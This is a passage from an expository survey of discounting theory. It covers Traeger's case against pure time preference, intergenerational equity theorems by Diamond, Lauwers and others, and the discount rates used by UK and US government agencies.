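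David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1978) developed a theory that allows for such preferences. Utility today depends on today's outcome and on the expected utility of what follows, but it need not be a simple sum of the two. Suppose a person adds the square of expected future utility to the utility of today's outcome, and future utility will be 1 or 0 with equal probability. If she won't learn which until tomorrow, her expected future utility today is 0.5, so the future contributes 0.25. If she learns today, the future contributes 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. So she prefers to learn today, even though she cannot act on the news.

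Models of this kind can imply a strong preference for learning outcomes early. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, cite a calculation that consumers in a well-known asset-pricing model would give up about 30 percent of lifetime consumption to learn everything early, even if the information didn't help them plan. They also cite an experiment in which roughly 40 percent of subjects were indifferent to when they learned the outcome.

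Kubler and colleagues instead study a model that discounts the utility of each period's certainty equivalent. This resembles the second method, but Baucells and Sarin's objection about postponed income does not apply because the model concerns consumption. A person with these preferences is indifferent to timing, and her attitude to risk is separate from her attitude to time. But she will generally want to revise her plans. For a standard class of utility functions, Kubler and colleagues prove that she sticks to her plans for consumption and investment exactly when her portfolio's certainty equivalent return in each period is the same whatever has happened before. When they relaxed this requirement in simulations based on a calibrated model of asset prices, the welfare losses ranged from very small to about 4 percent.

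### Traeger's case against pure time preference

Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, keeps time consistency and indifference to timing, and gives up pure time preference instead. The argument begins with a kind of risk aversion that discounted expected utility leaves out. Suppose a worker is indifferent between a job with a short vacation in each of two years and one with a long vacation in the first year and none in the second. She is then offered even odds of a long vacation followed by a short one, or a short vacation followed by none. Additive utility would make her indifferent between this lottery and either sure job. If she prefers the sure jobs, she is averse to risk in her total welfare over time, which Traeger calls intertemporal risk aversion.

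The theorem assumes a finite horizon and time-consistent preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and give an additive value function for sure streams. Traeger adds strict intertemporal risk aversion and two further conditions. Risk stationarity requires a person to rank lotteries over streams that start next year as she ranks the same lotteries when they start today, with a shared final outcome added to keep the horizon fixed. Timing indifference requires her not to care when she learns a result she cannot use. Together these conditions imply that the discount factor is 1.

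The conflict arises, for example, when a coin toss will make next year's welfare either 0 or 10. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.9 and evaluates risky welfare w with the utility function −exp(−0.1w). Risk stationarity requires her to use the same function in both years. If the toss takes place next year, she considers it equivalent to a sure welfare of 3.80 that year, which is worth 3.42 today. If it takes place today, she first discounts the possible results to 0 and 9, and considers the toss equivalent to a sure 3.52 today. She would therefore give up some welfare to have the coin tossed early, even though she can do nothing with the result.

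Discounting makes the earlier toss a smaller risk. She would stop preferring it only if her risk aversion fell from 0.1 to 0.09 next year, which would violate risk stationarity. With a discount factor of 1, the same function gives 3.80 in both cases. Traeger's final utility function is −exp(−ξ(v(x1) + ... + v(xn))), where v is the same scale in every year and ξ measures intertemporal risk aversion. It is a special case of Meyer's multiplicative form, with equal weight on every year.

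The result does not affect a person with additive utility, who is neutral toward risk in total welfare and can use any discount factor. Traeger calls her position "knife-edge," since the slightest intertemporal risk aversion would rule out discounting. Others can keep a discount factor by giving up one of the conditions. Giving up risk stationarity makes risk aversion depend on the calendar date, which Traeger considers arbitrary. A person who gives up timing indifference may pay for useless information, which Traeger considers irrational. An analyst can list the worried patient's anxiety as an outcome in the year she feels it, so she is not a clear counterexample. Timing indifference then rules out only paying for early news that relieves no anxiety. The case for risk stationarity seems weaker to the extent that people have good reasons to become more or less cautious over time, though Traeger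 would have the analyst model those reasons directly.

Even with a discount factor of 1, future welfare can get less weight if it is more uncertain. Suppose expected welfare is 5 in each of three years and the risks are independent. Welfare is certain in the first year, either 2 or 8 at even odds in the second, and either 0 or 10 at even odds in the third. With ξ = 0.1, the certainty equivalents are 5, 4.56 and 3.80. An observer who assumed discounted expected utility would infer weights of 1, 0.91 and 0.76 and might take the person to be impatient. But these weights depend on the risks. If a policy made welfare in the third year certain, its weight would rise to 1, whereas a weight due to pure time preference would stay at 0.76.

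## What the conditions imply for distant periods and future generations

So far the decision maker has been one person ranking her own outcomes, or a company or ministry ranking streams as if it were one person. Over several centuries, the outcomes go to different people, most of whom have no say in the ranking. A condition that seems reasonable for someone planning her own life may need a different justification when it is applied to future generations.

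Koopmans seems to have started with individual choice. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) point out in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* that his 1960 article was about a consumer's impatience, and that he gave the consumer an infinite future to avoid the complications of aging and death. They also report that Peter Diamond, who wrote with him on time perspective, did not think such results should decide how to treat future generations. Koopmans did apply the mathematics to generations in his later surveys of economic growth.

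Stationarity arguably suits a society better than a person. A person may rank the same two outcomes differently at 30 and at 80, but a society that expects to last indefinitely has no comparable old age. The common scale v is harder to apply to a society, because using it means comparing the welfare of different people. For this reason, the economist Hal Varian, whom Chambers and Echenique quote in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, called the choice of a social discount rate an ethical judgment.

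Over long periods, habit becomes a weaker objection to preferential independence, because people in 2200 will not have grown used to the incomes of 2100, but fairness becomes a stronger one. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, repeats an example from the economist Geir Asheim in which the first two generations can have welfare of either 0 and 0.75 or 0.25 each. Independence requires the same choice whatever welfare later generations will have. If they will all have 1, someone might choose 0 and 0.75 for the larger total. But if they will all have 0.25, that choice makes the first generation the poorest and the second the richest, when everyone could have been equal.

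Impatience is the hardest of the conditions to defend, because a generation that neglects the distant future harms other people, unlike a person who neglects her own old age. Chichilnisky and colleagues doubt that people's impatience about their own lives has any bearing on what they owe to those born later.

### Discounting welfare and discounting money

In *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, Kelleher (2024) explains two discount rates as hurdles that a policy must clear. With a pure time discount rate of δ, a policy that takes one unit of welfare from people this year must add at least 1 + δ units next year. The consumption discount rate is the corresponding hurdle for dollars. For a standard class of welfare functions, it is

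ρ = δ + ηg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

Suppose δ is zero, consumption grows at a rate g of 2 percent a year, and η is 1.5. The consumption discount rate is then 3 percent, even though everyone's welfare counts equally. After 100 years people consume about 7.2 times as much, and an extra dollar adds about 5 percent as much welfare as it does today. In the additive value function, δ comes from the weights and ηg from the shape of v. An analyst who uses a v that flattens as consumption rises, and also discounts at 3 percent to allow for growth, therefore counts growth twice.

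The consumption rate can also be negative. Chichilnisky and colleagues warn that uncontrolled climate change could make later generations very poor. If consumption fell by 1 percent a year in the example, the rate would be −1.5 percent, and an extra dollar would be worth more later than now. But the formula applies only to small changes, and *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* argues that most intergenerational problems involve larger ones.

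Only the pure rate of time preference weights people differently because of when they live. Chichilnisky and colleagues calculate that at a pure rate of 2 percent, a life starting 35 years from now counts about half as much as an otherwise identical life starting today.

### How quickly the weights shrink

At a pure rate of 3 percent, with a weight of 1 on year 1, year 100 has a weight of about 0.054 and year 500 about 0.0000004. Suppose welfare in any year can range from 0 to 1. An extra 0.1 in year 1 then outweighs raising welfare from 0 to 1 in every year after year 198. Any positive rate produces such a cutoff, though a lower rate makes it later. Graciela Chichilnisky calls this property dictatorship of the present.

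Harvey replaces pairwise invariance with the condition that tradeoffs between two periods depend on the ratio of their dates. The tradeoff between years 1 and 2 is then the same as the one between years 50 and 100. The weights become 1/t^r for some positive r. Harvey recommends these weights because they give more importance to the distant future and hence to future generations.

This is eventually true for every r, but it can take a long time. With r = 2, year 100 has a weight of 0.0001, less than one five-hundredth of its weight at a constant 3 percent rate. Year 500 has a weight of 0.000004, about ten times its weight at 3 percent. The weights are equal at about year 408, so everyone living between year 2 and that date would get more weight under the constant rate.

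A smaller r brings the crossing forward, but if welfare is 1 in every year, the total is

1 + 1/2^r + 1/3^r + ...,

which is finite only when r is greater than 1. With r = 1, a stream of 1 forever and a stream of 2 forever both have infinite totals, so the totals cannot rank them. Harvey can still allow such values of r by comparing only streams with finite totals, for example those that eventually return to a standard level worth zero. Harvey and Østerdal (2007), in *Integral-Value Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time*, similarly include a stream only if its sufficiently distant future has almost no effect on preference. This excludes some of the permanent changes that a planner concerned with future generations may most want to compare.

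When r is above 1, its exact value greatly affects how much weight falls on distant periods. About 60 percent of the total weight falls after year 100 with r = 1.1, compared with 0.6 percent with r = 2 and about 5 percent at a constant discount rate of 3 percent. The ratio condition by itself therefore does little to determine how much the next few centuries will count.

Slowly falling weights also conflict with stationarity, as Harvey's comparison of 2050 and 2051 showed. With r = 2, society would give up a unit of welfare in year 1 only for at least 4 units in year 2, but would give up a unit in year 100 for 1.02 units in year 101. Harvey and Østerdal suggest evaluating a policy with both slowly falling weights and weights that fall at a constant rate, then comparing the results.

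### The conflict with equal treatment

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and economist, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He nevertheless used a constant discount rate later in the same article. Lauwers explains that without such a rate, many paths can reach an infinite total, which leaves no unique best path.

Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking of infinite streams can be continuous and also satisfy equal treatment and sensitivity. Equal treatment means that swapping the welfare levels of any two generations leaves a stream equally good. Sensitivity means that a stream gets better whenever one generation gains and none loses. Over a finite horizon, adding up welfare with equal weights satisfies all three conditions, but a planner who stops at year 500 gives no weight to any later year.

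An example in Lauwers shows how stationarity causes trouble even without continuity. The example uses a stronger form of equal treatment, which also allows every pair of neighboring generations to swap places at once. Suppose that stream a gives welfare 1 to every odd-numbered generation and 0 to every even-numbered one, and that stream c does the reverse. Stream b is stream a with the first two generations swapped.

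Swapping every neighboring pair turns a into c, so all three streams are equally good. Both b and c begin with 0. By stationarity, we can drop that 0, so the rest of b, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), must be as good as the rest of c, which is a. It must therefore also be as good as c. But the rest of b differs from c only in giving the first generation 1 instead of 0, so by sensitivity, it must be better than c.

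One could respond to Diamond's theorem by dropping continuity, which Lauwers considers a technical condition that depends on how we measure the distance between streams. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete, sensitive and impartial rankings exist if we require only a very weak form of continuity. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without showing how to construct them.

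William Zame in 2007 and Lauwers in 2010 showed that a complete ranking that treats generations equally and responds to gains in welfare has no explicit description. Lauwers's version holds even when welfare is always either 0 or 1 and the ranking need only favor a change when infinitely many generations gain and none loses. A planner could know that such a ranking exists without having any rule for deciding which of two policies ranks higher.

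### What to give up

Koopmans accepted impatience. In his 1975 Nobel lecture, he said that discounting merely denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption that would require a large sacrifice now. He called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

Kenneth Arrow gave a related argument. Suppose every later generation gains 0.01 units for each unit the first generation gives up. If there is no discounting and every unit has equal value, the total gain is infinite, so the first generation should keep investing until it has almost nothing left. Arrow found equal treatment reasonable in itself, but he thought it wrong to demand so much of anyone.

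As Lauwers observes, Arrow's case assumes that later generations won't be worse off. Lauwers gives a different example, in which every generation can use a forest moderately and have welfare of 0.25. Alternatively, n generations can hold back and have 0.1 each, the next n can cut at full capacity and have 1 each, and everyone after them will have 0. On a scale where a constant stream scores its own level, the second plan scores (1 − y)(0.1 + y), where y is the discount factor raised to the power n. This reaches a maximum of 0.3025 at y = 0.45, which is more than the 0.25 from moderate use, so the best plan destroys the forest. A lower rate of pure time preference only postpones the loss, since the cutting starts after 79 generations with a discount factor of 0.99 per generation and after about 800 with a factor of 0.999.

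Lauwers would rather give up completeness. The overtaking criterion, for example, ranks one stream at least as high as another if its running total is never smaller from some date on. It cannot compare (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) with (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), because the first has the larger running total in odd periods and the second in even periods. A planner could accept such gaps if real policies rarely produce streams that the criterion cannot compare. But the criterion also ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which Lauwers considers a form of impatience.

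Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2012), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, keep completeness and stationarity but weaken other conditions. They also consider a sacrifice by the present generation that raises all later generations by the same amount. If the present generation is still better off than they are, the new stream is required to be at least as good as the old one. Moving from (100, 50, 50, ...) to (60, 51, 51, ...) is such a sacrifice, but it lowers a normalized discounted sum with a factor of 0.8 from 60 to 52.8, so the discounted sum violates the requirement.

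Their rules give weight to the present generation only if the future is better off. Otherwise a stream's score is the future's score, so the two streams in the example score 50 and 51. The plan that destroys the forest scores 0, and moderate use ranks first. Asheim and colleagues single out one of Koopmans's conditions as ethically questionable, namely that tradeoffs between the first two periods do not depend on later ones. The fairness example above concerns the same condition.

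The drawback is that these rules ignore some losses. They treat (100, 50, 50, ...) and (60, 50, 50, ...) as equally good, although in the second stream the first generation loses 40 and nobody gains. If welfare never falls from one generation to the next, the rules are the same as ordinary discounting, so they protect later generations only from becoming poorer than earlier ones.

Chichilnisky and colleagues instead restrict the futures they compare. They assume that humanity will eventually die out, that the expected number of people who ever live is finite, and that each person's welfare has upper and lower limits. Expected total welfare is then finite even without pure time preference, and each generation's weight is the probability that it will exist. With a constant population and a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, year 100 has a weight of about 0.91 and year 500 about 0.61.

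A discount factor of 0.999 would give the same weights, but these weights depend on a risk, so a policy that reduced the risk would raise them. The argument also depends on population growth, because if the population grew by more than 0.1 percent a year indefinitely, the expected number of people would be infinite.

### Whether economists need pure time preference

Ramsey's objection may not apply to everyone who uses a positive pure rate. In *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, Kelleher (2017) argues that the standard philosophical account ascribes a methodological commitment to economists that they need not accept. The multiattribute approach seems to allow a similar reply, since a weight of 0.054 on year 100 summarizes the tradeoffs in a ranking, and an economist can report it without claiming that welfare is less good because it comes later.

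Anyone who recommends a policy because of that ranking must still defend the tradeoffs. Kelleher considers three further objections and concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances. But the article ends with another argument that, if sound, would be decisive against the way much of welfare economics uses pure time preference.

Kelleher's 2024 chapter describes how economists use discounting in market models to find pollution taxes that would lead to an efficient outcome, one in which nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. This use of discounting does not compare welfare. Suppose people 100 years from now would pay $1,000 to avoid some damage. At 3 percent interest, $52 grows to about $1,000 in 100 years. If people today would accept less than $52 to stop the pollution, they could borrow that amount and leave the debt to those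 who benefit, and both sides would prefer the deal.

Kelleher thinks that philosophers' criticisms miss this use of interest rates. But the calculation requires the interest rates of an efficient economy, which probably differ from those we observe. It also typically assumes that present people have a right to pollute, which is part of what philosophers dispute.

*What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* argues that the rate of pure time preference within a life must equal the rate between generations to avoid strongly counterintuitive results, and that both could plausibly be zero. Suppose a planner allows pure time preference within a life but not between generations, discounting each person's welfare at 2 percent a year from birth but counting all births equally. Welfare in 2060 would then have a weight of 0.30 for someone born in 2000 and 0.67 for someone born in 2040. The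 planner would unintentionally favor the young over the old at the same date.

### Discount rates in government

Governments have to choose discount rates despite these disputes, and later officials usually inherit those rates. Webb's condition for keeping a discount schedule when officials' tastes change, called time tradeoff invariance, compares intervals of time. At a constant 3 percent, for example, ten years of better service starting now have the same weight as a little over fourteen years starting ten years from now. The condition requires a later official to weigh these two intervals equally, counting from her own date, even if she would rather improve hospitals than railways.

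Webb proves that this, together with some basic conditions on each official's preferences, is equivalent to using one discount schedule with utilities that may change. A ministry can use the result to see what it accepts by adopting a permanent schedule, but the result gives a new minister no reason to follow that schedule if she thinks her predecessors neglected the future.

A constant discount rate requires a further condition, time tradeoff consistency, under which two calendar intervals that have equal weight today must still have equal weight when a later official compares them. The United Kingdom's schedule violates this condition because its rate falls with delay, from 3.5 percent for up to 30 years to 3 percent for 31 to 75 years and 2.5 percent from 76 years on. British officials now discount the year between 80 and 81 years from now at 2.5 percent, but their successors will discount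 that same year at 3.5 percent once it is no more than 30 years away. If each rate applies only to the years in its own band, a benefit 100 years away has a weight of about 0.051, compared with 0.032 at a constant 3.5 percent.

Webb contrasts this schedule with a constant American rate of 2 percent, which comes from 2023 guidance that is no longer in force. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the White House budget office withdrew its 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis in early 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, likewise replaced the companion guidance on federal programs with the 1992 version. The 2 percent rate was also not constant. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the 2023 regulatory guidance lowered it gradually to 1.1 percent for long-term effects.

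The restored regulatory guidance tells agencies to use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric to Side Burner*. For effects on later generations, Chambers and Echenique cite a recommended range of 1 to 7 percent, which predates the 2023 revision. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at 1 percent and about $1,150 at 7 percent.

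Experts disagree almost as widely about the discount rate. Chambers and Echenique cite a survey by Martin Weitzman in which more than 2,000 economists gave an average rate of 3.96 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. One cautious response is to rank two policies only when the same one is better at every rate in an accepted range, which leaves many pairs unranked.

Weitzman proposed averaging the discount factors instead. If half of a panel favors 1 percent and half favors 7 percent, the average discount factor for a benefit 10 years away is 0.71, equivalent to a rate of 3.5 percent. At 100 years, the average is 0.185, equivalent to a rate of 1.7 percent, because the discount factor at 7 percent is almost zero by then. The panel's average schedule therefore violates stationarity, even though each member's constant rate satisfies it.
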